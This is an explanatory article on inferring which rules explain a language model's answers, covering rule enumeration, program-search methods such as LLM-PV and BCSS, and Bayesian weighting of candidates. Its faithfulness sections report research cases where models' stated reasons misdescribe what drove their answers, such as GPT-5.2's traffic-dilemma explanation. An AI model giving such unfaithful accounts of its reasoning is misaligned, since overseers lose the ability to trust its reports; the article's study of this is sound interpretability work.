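# Finding the rules that could explain a model's outputs, and choosing inputs to tell them apart

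## Why the same outputs fit many rules

When a language model answers the same kind of question many times, such as whether a loan applicant is a good risk or whether a patient has heart disease, its answers usually follow some pattern. People who depend on those answers have reason to want the pattern in a form they can check. A *rule* is such a pattern stated in words or code, as a mapping from inputs to outputs that someone can apply to an input nobody has tried. The *target model* is the model whose outputs need explaining, and the *examiner* is whoever tries to explain them.

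Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought) or give a reason afterwards. Either text may name a rule. This *stated rule* is one of several possible explanations of the answers.

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence at hand does not settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples.

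A few outputs from a model leave a very large number of possible rules. Take yes/no questions about the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A rule assigns yes or no to each number, so there are 2^100 rules. Three answers fix three of the numbers and leave 97 free, so 2^97 rules, about 1.6 × 10^29, still fit. Each further answer halves the count, and elimination alone leaves a single rule only after all 100 numbers have been tested. If the inputs can be any text, elimination never leaves a single rule. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) notes that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many computer programs that differ on unseen inputs.

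Nearly all of these rules are silly, and people ignore them without effort. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Tenenbaum showed eight subjects a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and asked how likely other numbers were to fit it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, the subjects overwhelmingly rated powers of two near 1 and other test numbers near 0. The four numbers don't imply that rule, since they also fit "even numbers", "all numbers under 80" and Tenenbaum's own absurd example, "all powers of two, except 32 or 4".

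That experiment tested human common sense, and an examiner has no good reason to assume that a model's answers follow the rule that seems obvious to a person. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, ran the same game on five language models. When they simply asked the question, they found no strong sign that the models' answers followed the most specific rule available. Once the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o's answers came close to the human pattern. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that after seeing one number, OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, whereas people had already begun to generalise. These models are old, and newer ones may differ.

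The choice among rules matters because rules that agree on every case seen so far can give different answers on new ones, sometimes very different. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) reports a traffic dilemma given to GPT-5.2, in which driving on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive on, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, so that driving on would kill the women, the model swerved. "Take no active measures" fits only the first answer. "Spare the women" fits both, but so do many other rules. A reader who had only the first answer and its explanation would have predicted the second one wrongly.

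In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 217 of them make a central claim that depends on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The figure is approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

### A running example

The following example is a constructed one, small enough to carry through by hand. An examiner chooses numbers from 1 to 100 and asks a target model whether each belongs to a certain set. The model answers yes to 8, 16 and 64, and it states its rule as "powers of two". Four candidate rules fit the three answers. (The same four turn up in the number-game data of Padmanabhan and colleagues, as the rules that fit the pair 16 and 32.)

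| Candidate rule | Weight | How many numbers from 1 to 100 get a yes | Answer at 32 | Answer at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: powers of two | 0.4 | 7 | yes | no |
| B: even numbers | 0.3 | 50 | yes | yes |
| C: multiples of 4 | 0.2 | 25 | yes | yes |
| D: multiples of 8 | 0.1 | 12 | yes | yes |

Each weight is the probability that the examiner assigns to a rule. A rule's probability before an answer comes in is its *prior*, and its probability afterwards is its *posterior*. If the target model applies its rule without error, updating means removing the rules that an answer contradicts and rescaling the rest so that they sum to 1. Suppose that "powers of two" began at 0.20 and that the four rules that fit all three answers, including this one, began with a total of 0.50. The other 0.50 was on rules such as "multiples of 16", which 8 excludes, and "numbers below 50", which 64 excludes. The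 posterior of "powers of two" is then 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The weights in the table already reflect the three answers, so counting those answers again would be a mistake. These weights are the prior for the next question.

The four weights sum to 1, so every other rule has weight zero, including "all powers of two, except 32 or 4". The examiner is assuming that one of the four rules is correct, and that assumption may be false.

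It also matters that the examiner chose the inputs. Tenenbaum's subjects believed they were seeing random draws from the hidden set, and random draws carry extra information, because three numbers drawn at random from the 50 even ones would seldom all be powers of two. In his model of the inference, the three draws 8, 16 and 64 are (50/7)^3, or about 364, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". That factor doesn't apply here, because the inputs are all powers of two only because the examiner chose them, and under all four rules the model was certain to answer yes to each.

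*Entropy* measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the weights. For the table, this is 0.529 + 0.521 + 0.464 + 0.332 = 1.846 bits. Four equally probable rules would give 2 bits, and a single certain rule would give 0.

A *query* is one test input that the examiner gives the target model, recording its answer. Suppose the next query is 32. The probability of a yes is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1, because 32 satisfies all four rules. A yes therefore leaves every weight unchanged, and the entropy stays at 1.85 bits. To someone considering only "powers of two", the answer would feel like confirmation, but it confirms the other three rules equally well. Peter Wason's number task is the classic study of people who test a hunch this way. Of the 100 numbers, 53 cannot separate any of the candidates, because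 8, 16, 32 and 64 satisfy all four rules and the 49 odd numbers above 1 satisfy none. The remaining 47 separate at least two of the candidates.

This is also how to show that the answers so far are too few. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) argues that, for examples placed in a model's prompt, it is enough to build two continuations that agree with every example seen and disagree on the case in question, as rules A and B do at 24. The paper also proves that if an endless run of examples would fix the answer to a question, some finite part of the run already fixes it, though not necessarily a short one.

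A *no* at 32 would contradict all four candidates. The true rule might be missing from the list, the model might have slipped, or the examiner's software might have misread the reply. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length, that a failed prediction shows that something in a set of assumptions is wrong but not which one. Slips are a real possibility with language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that the same model can give different outputs to an identical input on different runs, and warns against treating a single run as definitive.

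### Two questions about a stated reason

So far we have treated the target model's own explanation, "powers of two", as just one of the four candidate rules. Whether it deserves more weight than the others depends on its *faithfulness*. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes the factors responsible for the model's prediction. Barez and colleagues add that it should identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another in guiding the decision, though it need not spell out every internal computation. Mayne and colleagues give a criterion that an examiner can measure, which is that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions than someone who has not.

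The literature often uses the same word for a second question, whether the answer causally depends on the written reasoning, so that altering the text would alter the answer. Barez and colleagues list this dependence as a requirement, along with the relevance of each step, completeness, and soundness (meaning that the reasoning is correct by the usual standards). Soundness is an odd requirement, because they concede that a model can itself reason badly, in which case a true account of its reasoning would be unsound. Yet they call the four requirements jointly necessary.

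Whether a model's answer depends on its written explanation is a separate question from whether the explanation is right about what decided the answer. Siegel and colleagues distinguish models that explain and then predict from models that predict and then explain. When a model predicts first, its answer cannot depend on the explanation that follows, but that explanation may still be right about what decided the answer. Now suppose a model copies a wrong number from a hint in the prompt into its last line of working, never mentions the hint, and reads its answer off that line. Changing the line changes the answer, so the answer does depend on the text, but the text doesn't show where the number came from. Barez and colleagues discuss a case much like this, in which the perimeter of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 comes out as 32. They class it as a failure of dependence because the written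 steps are not the fundamental reasons for the conclusion. That seems to confuse the two questions.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a chain of thought. Write P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer. The chain is *sufficient* if H(A | C), the entropy left in the answer once the chain is known, is low. It is *complete* if I(P; A | C) is near zero, so someone who has read the chain would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. It is *necessary* if disturbing the chain changes the answer. The three properties are logically independent. For instance, a chain can be necessary but leave out something in the prompt that mattered. Only an experiment can establish necessity, because transcripts alone do not show what the answer would have been with a different chain.

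The same outputs can also leave open whether a model uses its intermediate steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) shows this with small models trained on arithmetic chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. If every training chain is correct, a model could compute the final number from the middle step or directly from the first expression, and its outputs would be the same. Replacing 18 with 30 distinguishes the two rules, because a model that uses the middle step should then give 11, while one that skips it should still give 96. Models trained on correct chains used the middle step. When the rate of errors in the training chains' middle steps passed a critical level, models shifted towards skipping it.

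A model can depend on its reasoning in different ways, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) contrasts two kinds of test for this. Earlier tests cut the reasoning short or remove steps to see whether the model needs it. The paper's own test inserts an error to see whether the reasoning constrains what follows even when it is wrong.

It is clearer to use *faithful* only for the first question. A stated rule is then faithful if it correctly describes what determines the model's answers. In the running example, new numbers can test this. If the target model answers yes to 24, that is evidence against "powers of two", whether or not the written words helped produce the yes. To learn whether they did, the examiner would have to edit them, say by changing "16 is a power of two" to "16 is not a power of two", and see whether the answer changes. Some rival rules agree on every input, so no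 new number can tell them apart.

The examiner first lists candidate rules, including the rule the model stated, and weights them by how well they fit the answers already collected. The examiner then queries the model on an input where the candidates disagree, updates the weights, and repeats until one candidate, or a group that no available input can separate, holds enough of the weight to stop. Finally, the examiner compares what remains with the stated rule.

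## Drawing up the candidate rules

The later steps cannot find a rule that is missing from the list of candidates. If the examiner leaves out the right rule, they will keep updating among wrong ones, possibly with growing confidence. Drawing candidates from several sources reduces this risk. Each candidate must reproduce the answers already collected, or nearly all of them if the target model sometimes makes errors.

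### Enumerating the rules of a small language

The most thorough method is to fix a small language for writing rules and list every rule in it, so that finding a candidate doesn't depend on someone thinking of it. For example, a language with two templates, "multiples of k" and "powers of k", where k runs from 2 to 100, contains 198 rules. Only four of them fit the three yes answers in the running example (8, 16 and 64), and these are candidates A to D in the table.

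The list of candidate rules depends heavily on the choice of language, though. A third template, "numbers below k", would add 36 more rules that fit, from "below 65" to "below 100". Allowing any two of the original rules to be joined by "and" would add 19,503 combinations to check. Programmers have long accepted the limits of purpose-built languages. Chan and Cotterell explain that a computer can list the programs in such a language that fit the examples, but that many rules can't be written in it.

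A general-purpose language such as Python can express almost any rule, but it allows too many programs to enumerate. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, count about 1.2 × 10^21 ten-character strings from a 128-character alphabet, and few interesting programs are that short.

This is a pity, because enumeration needs very little data. Suppose that some program of length L, in an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, computes the true rule, and that a search goes through programs from the shortest upwards until one fits all m examples. Singhal and colleagues give the standard bound on how often that program will be wrong on new inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

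[L ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)] / m.

For L = 10, |Σ| = 128, δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, the bound is (48.5 + 8.3) / 1,000, or 5.7%. It assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the same population as the new inputs, but 8, 16 and 64 were not.

### Asking a language model for rules

A *proposal model* is a language model that writes candidate rules. The examiner shows it the inputs and answers collected so far, asks for rules that could explain the answers, tests each suggestion on the inputs, and keeps those that reproduce the answers. Bad suggestions fail this test, so the proposal model can be unreliable as long as it writes good rules often enough. If a fifth of its suggestions are good, five independent tries will include at least one good rule 67% of the time, and twenty tries will 99% of the time.

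The proposal model can write its rules in words or in code. Code is usually better, because a computer can run it on thousands of inputs and it gives the same output each time. A rule in words needs interpretation ("large numbers" doesn't specify a cutoff), but words may be the only sensible option for a rule like "refuse if the request sounds hostile".

Translating a rule from words into code can introduce mistakes. *Experimental diffusion reveals structural simplification of emerging social norms* (Yu and Thompson, 2026) compared programs that people and a language model had written from the same verbal messages to predict how participants would play a game. The model's programs predicted better, partly because the human annotators occasionally made small coding errors with large effects. One annotator meant to write a rule in which two players took turns at the cheapest spot, but forgot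 to make the assignment depend on the round. An examiner who scored that program would have rejected the intended rule, which might have been right.

Singhal and colleagues built LLM-PV (propose and verify) to replace enumeration. The method uses 200 labelled examples. It gives 100 of them to a proposal model, which writes up to five Python programs. It then discards duplicates and programs that don't run, tests the rest on the other 100 examples, and returns the program with the fewest errors. The method never gives the proposal model these results, so the score is a fair test.

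Singhal and colleagues tested LLM-PV on 13 yes/no rules with inputs of length 100. The rules included whether a string is a palindrome, whether a 100-digit number is prime, and whether ten unknown positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. With GPT-5-Thinking as the proposal model and tools for running code, LLM-PV reached 100% accuracy on 10 of the 13, measured on 10,000 new inputs per rule. Without tools, the same model reached 100% on one rule and stayed near chance on most of the others. The researchers attribute the difference to active testing, since a model with tools can run a draft, see where it fails and revise it before submitting. The three open-weight models, which had no tools, occasionally recovered a rule but otherwise mostly scored near 50%.

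LLM-PV recovered ordinary primality perfectly, but reached only 80.6% accuracy when the rule was whether the input *plus 47* was prime. The shifted rule is barely longer, but people rarely have a reason to write it, and a proposal model has presumably seen little like it. LLM-PV did no better than chance on a rule that took its yes or no from SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. That program is also short, but nothing in its outputs indicates how they were produced.

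These targets were all programs, which follow an exact rule without error, but a language model's behaviour may have no short exact description. Singhal and colleagues' trials on ordinary tables of data are perhaps closer to that case, and in them LLM-PV did only about as well as standard statistical learners. In predicting income from census records, for instance, it scored 75.8%, while the best of the others scored 77.7%.

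LLM-PV returns a single rule. An examiner should also keep the other rules that fit equally well, because the inputs on which they disagree with the returned rule are the ones worth trying next.

### Editing a known rule

The examiner often knows the right answers, and so has a correct rule to start from. A model that applies a marking scheme slightly wrongly may well be following a rule close to it. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) built a search method called Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis (BCSS) on this assumption.

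ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few worked examples, each a grid before and after some transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. BCSS takes one wrong answer to these puzzles at a time and looks for a program that would have produced it.

1. It starts from a *reference program* that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a purpose-built language of 160 grid operations. People had written these programs for the 400 training puzzles. For the evaluation puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and managed 361.
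2. A proposal model (also a Gemini) receives the puzzle, the language, the reference program and the wrong answer. It suggests which lines to replace so that the program would give that answer. It has five tries with a limit of two lines, five with four and five with eight.
3. Software makes the replacements, deletes any lines that no longer affect the result, and runs the edited program on the test grid.
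4. BCSS keeps the program only if its output matches the wrong answer. Small grids must match in every cell. Grids of ten or more cells may differ in up to two, to allow for misplaced clicks.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two worked examples but fails on the third.

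LeGris and colleagues first ran BCSS on people's mistakes, after removing blank grids, copied grids and answers with only one or two wrong cells. It produced 8,246 programs, which together account for 49.1% of 7,402 wrong attempts, or 42.7% if every cell has to match. BCSS found a median of two different programs, and up to twelve, for each distinct wrong answer it could reproduce.

LeGris and colleagues also searched without the proposal model, trying every possible change to a single line on the training puzzles, more than 16 million edited programs in all. This reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts, roughly half the share that BCSS reproduced with 15 suggestions per answer. Many of the mistakes are more than one edit away from the reference program, and there are soon too many combinations of edits to try them all.

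They then gave the training puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort, and to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The most capable current models solve nearly all of these puzzles, so weaker models make more errors to study. The table covers only the training puzzles, and its last two columns show the shares of wrong answers that BCSS reproduced.

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers reproduced | Partial match | Alternative rule |
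|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 22.1% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 19.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 33.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 33.6% | 7.3% |

A *partial-match* program, such as the one that picks the rightmost shape, gives the solver's wrong answer and fits some, but not all, of the worked examples. An *alternative rule* fits every worked example but gives a different answer on the test grid from the one the puzzle's designer intended. A solver who followed an alternative rule made no error of reasoning, since the examples allowed it. Across both sets of puzzles, partial matches account for 20.9% of the human errors that BCSS reproduced, and alternative rules for 1.7%.

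That leaves about 77% of the reproduced human errors with programs that fit none of the worked examples. A person who studied three examples would be unlikely to settle on a rule that fits none of them. Some of these programs may describe a slip in carrying out a sensible rule, and others may be edits that happen to produce the same grid as the person did. The same doubt applies to the highest figure in the table. BCSS reproduced more of GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low effort than at high effort, but 84% of the reproduced low-effort errors correspond to programs that fit no worked example, compared with 60% at high effort. A high rate of reproduction is therefore weak evidence that a solver was following a rule.

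LeGris and colleagues also tested BCSS on 148 errors they had planted by editing correct programs. When BCSS could change up to three lines, it found a program that produced the same grid for all but one of the errors. But whatever the limit on edits, it recovered the planted program only about two thirds of the time. In one example, a square should change colour but its centre keeps the old one. That grid could come from a program that recolours only the background cells around the centre, or from one that draws the ring and leaves out the step that fills the middle. So even under favourable conditions, a search often finds a program that gives the same answer as the original but works differently.

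BCSS has other limits. It has modelled only errors, so it doesn't explain how solvers reached their correct answers. Its edits replace lines but never add any, so it will tend to miss a solver whose rule is more elaborate than the right one. It also stays close to the reference program by design. The half of the errors it failed to reproduce may come from rules further from that program, or from no rule at all.

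BCSS can start from a single answer because the reference program supplies most of the content, but a program that matches that answer has been tested on only one grid. LLM-PV needs no reference program, and it tests the program it returns on a hundred examples that the proposal model never saw. An examiner who knows the intended rule could reasonably use both methods, first editing the intended rule to get candidates near it, then asking a proposal model for rules without showing it the intended one.

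### Programs that imitate language models

A few other researchers have written code to reproduce a language model's behaviour. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had four models play rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple computer opponents and collected 90,000 moves from each. They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly revises programs with a language model and uses a score to choose which revisions to build on. The starting program chose each move with equal probability. Programs scored higher for predicting moves in games not used to fit them and for being easy to read, according to a standard measure that counts the operators and operands in the code.

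These programs give probabilities for the next move instead of a single answer, so they are useful when the target model's outputs vary from run to run. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate model of its opponent than the best simple program for human players. Wang and colleagues warn that programs chosen for how well they predict behaviour may not reflect what causes it.

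In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project for a Stanford course, Tey and Jiang asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy a house, given its cost, floor area and distance from a school. A short program matched 87% of the model's answers on held-out cases. It answered yes if the house cost less than 150,000, had more than 1,000 square feet and was more than 0.2 from the school, and no otherwise. In a second task, the model chose its favourite of two numbers, and the rule "always choose the second" matched 72% of its choices.

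Both results are only leads. The 87% is hard to judge without knowing how often the model answered no, since a program that always predicted no might also have scored well. For the choice between two numbers, guessing would score about 50%, and the program still mispredicts more than a quarter of the model's choices. The examiner should add "always the second" to the list and look for a rule that predicts better, such as one that combines position with size.

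### Adding the stated rule and the obvious suspects

The examiner adds the target model's own stated rule to the list even if no search has produced it, because they will eventually want to compare it with its rivals. The rule may first need to be made more precise. If the model's explanation for rejecting an applicant is that their debts were high for their income, the examiner has to decide what "high" means, and it is safer to list several versions with different thresholds than to guess one. Thresholds are easy to get slightly wrong. When Tey and Jiang tested their method on known programs, the hardest was one that converted marks into letter grades. The method tended to find the right structure but misplace a boundary, for example at 90 instead of 93.

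The examiner should also add rules that a suspicious reader would think of, such as favouring the second option, the longer text or the familiar name. In Mayne and colleagues' traffic dilemma, the suspected cue was the gender of the people on the road. A list drawn only from the model's explanation would have left it out.

BCSS gives some support for this advice. LeGris and colleagues had a language model sort the programs by type of error. The most common type, for people and for both models, was applying the right operation to the wrong attribute, such as position instead of rarity. This type made up 45% of the human errors that BCSS reproduced on the training puzzles, and 61% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The sorting agreed with the known type for only 85% of the planted errors, but the lead over the other types is large. They also found that programs matching wrong answers were shorter than those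 the same search found for correct answers. Simplified versions of the intended rule, with a condition or an exception removed, are therefore worth including too.

### Merging rules that behave alike

A list from several sources will contain the same rule many times. "Even numbers", "multiples of two" and "numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" are three wordings of one rule, and a proposal model can write a dozen Python versions of it. Comparing the texts won't catch all the duplicates. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always agree, so it is more practical to compare their outputs.

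Chan and Cotterell group the candidates using a fixed comparison set, a random sample of the kind of inputs the examiner cares about. They run every candidate on every input in the set and put candidates with identical outputs into one *equivalence class*. A candidate that crashes or runs too long on an input gets a special error output, so that all candidates can be compared. The weight of a class is the total weight of its members. This grouping uses no queries, because it runs only the candidates and not the target model.

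Leaving duplicate rules unmerged inflates the entropy of the list. Suppose the examiner enters "powers of two" twice in different words and splits its weight of 0.4 into 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy rises from 1.85 to 2.25 bits, and no query can remove the extra 0.4 bits because both versions give the same answer for every input.

How large should the comparison set be? If it contains only 12, 20 and 24, "even numbers" and "multiples of 4" both give three yeses and end up in one class, although they differ at 10. Chan and Cotterell give a bound that helps. Let p be the prior of a candidate that agrees with the true rule on all N inputs in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs on which the candidate is wrong is at most

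[ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / N.

With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 7.6% for a set of 100 inputs and 3.0% for 256. The prior has to be fixed before the set is drawn. Chan and Cotterell varied N from 2 to 256 in their experiments on recovering Python functions. With small sets, the classes were so coarse that the procedure often returned a program that matched the true function on the whole set but was wrong elsewhere. With large sets, it found the right class less often, but when it did, the program was much more likely to be correct.

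Two rules in the same class may still be different. "Powers of two" and "divisors of 64" pick out the same seven numbers between 1 and 100, but only the first includes 128. If the examiner only cares about numbers up to 100, merging them does no harm. Otherwise, the comparison set has to include larger numbers.

After merging, the number of classes shows how varied the list is, so fifty suggestions that fall into two classes count as only two candidates. The examiner can then ask the proposal model again, with a different prompt, a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes its output more varied) or a request for rules that disagree with those already found. Chan and Cotterell found that the choice of prompt and temperature reduced a common failure, in which their procedure committed too early to one class.

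Even a list with several classes can be narrow. All four candidates in the running example concern divisibility, and the list omits "numbers greater than 7", an ordinary rule that also fits 8, 16 and 64. This omission affects which queries look worthwhile. Querying 9 cannot separate the four candidates from one another, but it would separate all of them from "numbers greater than 7".

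## Weighing the candidates against the answers

Bayes' rule gives the weight of each candidate after an answer comes in. For candidates h₁ to h_K, an input x and an answer y,

P(hᵢ | x, y) = P(hᵢ) · P(y | x, hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(hⱼ) · P(y | x, hⱼ).

P(hᵢ) is the rule's prior. P(y | x, hᵢ) is its *likelihood*, the probability that a model following hᵢ would answer y to input x. The examiner multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their total so that the weights sum to 1 again.

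Suppose the examiner queries 12 in the running example and the target model answers no. If the model applies its rule without error, the likelihood is 1 for a rule that predicts no and 0 for a rule that predicts yes. If the model departs from its rule 10% of the time (a *noise rate* of 10%), the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1.

| Candidate rule | Prior | Prediction at 12 | Posterior, exact rules | Prior × likelihood, 10% noise | Posterior, 10% noise |
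|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: powers of two | 0.4 | no | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| B: even numbers | 0.3 | yes | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| C: multiples of 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| D: multiples of 8 | 0.1 | no | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The two posteriors look similar, but the zeros matter if the model sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it follows "even numbers" but mistakenly answers no to 12, then correctly answers yes to 24 and 10. With exact rules, the yes to 24 eliminates "powers of two" and leaves only "multiples of 8". The yes to 10 then eliminates that rule too, so no candidate is left. With 10% noise, the same three answers bring "even numbers" back up to 0.64, compared with 0.21 for "multiples of 8".

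More generally, if the noise rate is ε, a rule that mispredicts k of n answers has a posterior proportional to its prior times ε^k (1 − ε)^(n−k). Each extra miss divides this product by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 at 10% noise and 99 at 1%. If the examiner sets the rate too low, one noisy answer can nearly eliminate the right rule. Setting it too high means they will need more queries than necessary.

Allowing for noise also brings back rules that the examiner had discarded. In the running example, half of the original probability was on rules such as "multiples of 16", which contradicted one of the first three answers. If each of those rules missed only one answer, together they would hold a tenth of the total weight under 10% noise. An examiner who expects occasional wrong answers should therefore keep rules that fail on only a few answers, though the example leaves them out to stay small.

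### Where the prior comes from

The simplest prior gives every candidate the same weight, but this favors whichever kind of rule has the most candidates. If the examiner added the 36 rules from "numbers below 65" to "numbers below 100" to the four candidates, a uniform prior would put 90% of the weight on thresholds. In his model of the number game, Tenenbaum avoided this by giving half of the probability to mathematical properties and half to intervals of consecutive numbers, then dividing each half among its members.

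Another common prior favours short rules. In its strict form, it gives an L-bit program a probability proportional to 2^(−L). With an alphabet of 128 characters, each extra character takes 7 bits and divides the prior by 128. At 10% noise, a rule would need 23 answers in its favour to make up for ten extra characters. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) judged an exponential penalty far too harsh for rules written in words. They made the prior inversely proportional to the number of words, so a ten-word rule starts with half the weight of a five-word one.

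Priors of this kind depend on how each rule is worded. In the running example, a word-count prior would give "even numbers" 0.33 and the other three rules 0.22 each, because "even numbers" has two words and the others have three. If the examiner wrote "multiples of two" instead, all four rules would have the same prior.

A language model can also supply the prior, through the probability it gives to each rule's wording. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) compared a prior of this kind from a small model trained on code with a prior fitted to eight people's ratings in the number game. With 50 to 100 proposed rules, the code model's prior predicted held-out ratings fairly well, and the fitted prior predicted them very closely.

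A prior fitted to people helps predict people, but the examiner wants to predict a model. Ellis found that GPT-4's own judgments in the game were quite different from people's. *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine judgments, reports another case. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, only two of eleven people thought 41 was likely to come next, but every model said it was in all ten of its runs, giving the reason that all the numbers were odd. The researchers chose this case because the disagreement was severe, so it isn't typical. Still, it is a reason to fit the prior to records of similar models' answers, if the examiner has any.

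A proposal model that has seen the answers will suggest rules that fit them, so how often it suggests a rule already reflects the evidence. If the examiner uses that frequency as a prior and then multiplies by the likelihood, the answers are counted twice. The standard correction divides each rule's weight by the probability that the proposal model would suggest it. Ellis couldn't get those probabilities from GPT-4, so he removed duplicate suggestions and weighted each remaining rule by prior times likelihood, regardless of how often it had come up.

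A prior that strongly favors a wrong rule can keep the right one from being chosen. Exact rules that fit every answer so far keep their original relative weights, however many answers there are. Chan and Cotterell's procedure stops as soon as one equivalence class holds more than half of the weight. They prove that it returns a wrong class exactly when some class with a larger prior than the true one fits the answers to every query made. If "powers of two" had started at 0.6, the procedure would have returned it without making any queries. They also find that the miscalibration of language-model priors limits the method's accuracy.

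The best protection against a poorly chosen prior is to recompute the weights under two or three different priors, which requires no new queries. If the leading rule changes with the prior, the answers aren't yet enough to choose between the rules.

### When narrow rules deserve extra credit

The factor of 364 that random draws would give "powers of two" over "even numbers" illustrates what Tenenbaum calls the *size principle*. If a rule picks out |h| numbers, the likelihood of n random draws from them is 1/|h|^n, so narrower rules gain on broader ones with every example that fits both. People seem to reason this way. Tenenbaum's full model accounted for 91% of the variation in his subjects' ratings, against 74% for a version that only checked whether each rule fitted the examples.

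A narrow rule gets no such credit when the examiner chooses the inputs. The examiner would choose the same inputs whichever rule was true, so the probability of choosing them cancels out of Bayes' rule. A narrow rule can still gain, but only by correctly predicting a "no", as "powers of two" did for the input 12.

Narrow rules do deserve credit when the target model produces the examples, because the rule then influences which numbers appear. Suppose the examiner asks the model for three members of the set, and it outputs 8, 16 and 64. The same goes for a log that contains only the loan applicants a model approved. Even then, the full factor of 364 is probably too large, because it assumes that the model picks every member equally often, and a model may well produce familiar numbers first. Allowing for noise lowers the factor only slightly. In Ellis's version of the likelihood, each example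 comes from the set with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from all 100 numbers, which gives a factor of 317 when ε = 0.1.

Who picks the examples affects human learners too. *Sampling assumptions*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum on the invented word "wug", which could mean any circle with lines in it or only the blue ones. Children and adults were much more likely to settle on the blue ones when a teacher had picked the examples than when the learner had. Lewis and Frank ran five experiments to replicate this result and found the same effect, but smaller. If a proposal model saw 8, 16 and 64 without being told where they came from, it might make a similar inference and suggest only narrow rules, so it is worth stating in the prompt that the examiner chose the inputs.

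### Revising rules in words after each answer

So far the list of candidates has stayed fixed while the weights changed. But a list of rules in words is never complete, and a single answer can make every rule on it look poor. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues developed a method that revises the rules and their weights together, keeping a small pool of rules and updating it after each experiment.

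1. A proposal model (GPT-4 Turbo) looks at the first result and suggests simple rules.
2. After each new experiment, GPT-3.5 translates the rules into code, and the method scores each rule by how well it predicts the results.
3. The method keeps the best rules as they are and asks the proposal model to modify the worst. For instance, "there must be a green block" might become "there are two green blocks" or "there must be a blue block".
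4. It computes new weights from the prior and the likelihood, then draws a new pool at random in proportion to the weights. Weak rules tend to drop out, and strong ones may appear several times.

The researchers tried both exact rules and *fuzzy* ones, which hold only some of the time. A fuzzy rule has two noise rates, and the method averages over their possible values instead of fixing them. Under the prior, on average, a case that satisfies the rule gets a yes 70% of the time, and a case that violates it gets a no 90% of the time. If those averages were fixed rates, the no at 12 in the running example would leave "powers of two" at 0.60, "even numbers" at 0.15, "multiples of 4" at 0.10 and "multiples of 8" at 0.15. "Even numbers" keeps more weight than it did under 10% noise because a case that satisfies the rule is now more likely to get a no.

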